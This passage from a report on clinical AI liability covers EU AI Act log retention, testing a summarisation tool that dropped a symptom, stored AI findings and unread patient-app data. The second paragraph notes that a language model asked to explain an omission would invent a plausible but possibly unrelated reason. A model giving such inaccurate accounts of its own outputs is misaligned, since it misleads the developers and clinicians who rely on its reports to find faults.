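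IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2 Aug* warns that many organisations would offer only an organisational chart as proof of oversight. It recommends recording who the reviewer is, what they have the authority to decide, what should prompt them to intervene and whom they should alert. Article 26 of the Act will require organisations to keep automatic logs for at least six months. Patients in many places have two or three years to sue, so a clinic that deleted its logs after six months could lose the evidence before a patient brings a claim.

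The logs would show that the double vision was in the transcript and not in the summary, but not why the software dropped it. If prompted to explain the omission, the language model would produce a plausible explanation that might have nothing to do with the real cause. The developer could learn more by running the same transcript through the same version of the software 100 times. If the symptom was missing from 30 of the summaries, the developer would have a fault to fix and a way to check whether the fix worked. This test is possible only if the clinic recorded which version it used and the developer still has that version.

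Detailed logs may also add to the pressure on doctors to agree with the AI. *Radiologist burnout* notes that some hospitals permanently store the AI's findings with the images. A lawyer could later use these records to find every disagreement between the doctor and the software.

### Data that nobody reads

A clinic can also be at fault when no clinician has approved the AI's output because nobody looked at it. For *Balancing risks and benefits*, Hipgrave, Goldie and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 mental health workers, mostly Australian, and showed them a video demonstration of a therapy chatbot. One recalled that the user in the video reported feeling suicidal, and asked, "who gets flagged to follow up on that?"

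A clinic that asks patients to report symptoms every day encourages them to believe that someone will act on the answers. If a patient reported double vision through the clinic's app on a Saturday and nobody read the entry until Tuesday, the patient could argue that a careful clinic would have read it sooner, or at least warned that nobody would read it over the weekend. It isn't clear how far courts will extend this argument to thousands of sensor readings that no person could review. They might instead ask whether the clinic had a reasonable way to find the dangerous ones. Sending the data to the patient as well doesn't remove the problem. The US rule against information blocking often lets patients see a test result before their doctor does, but the doctor who ordered the test still has to follow it up.

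The safest course is to decide who will read each kind of data, and how soon, before collecting it, and to tell patients this on the screen where they type. Software can help by putting urgent entries at the top, as RECOVER does for cancer patients, but Illinois therapists may not be allowed to use such software. An app that searched clients' diaries for suicidal remarks might count as detecting a mental state, which the law there forbids. An Illinois therapist who collected diaries through an app would be responsible for all of them and might have to read every one to find the dangerous entries.
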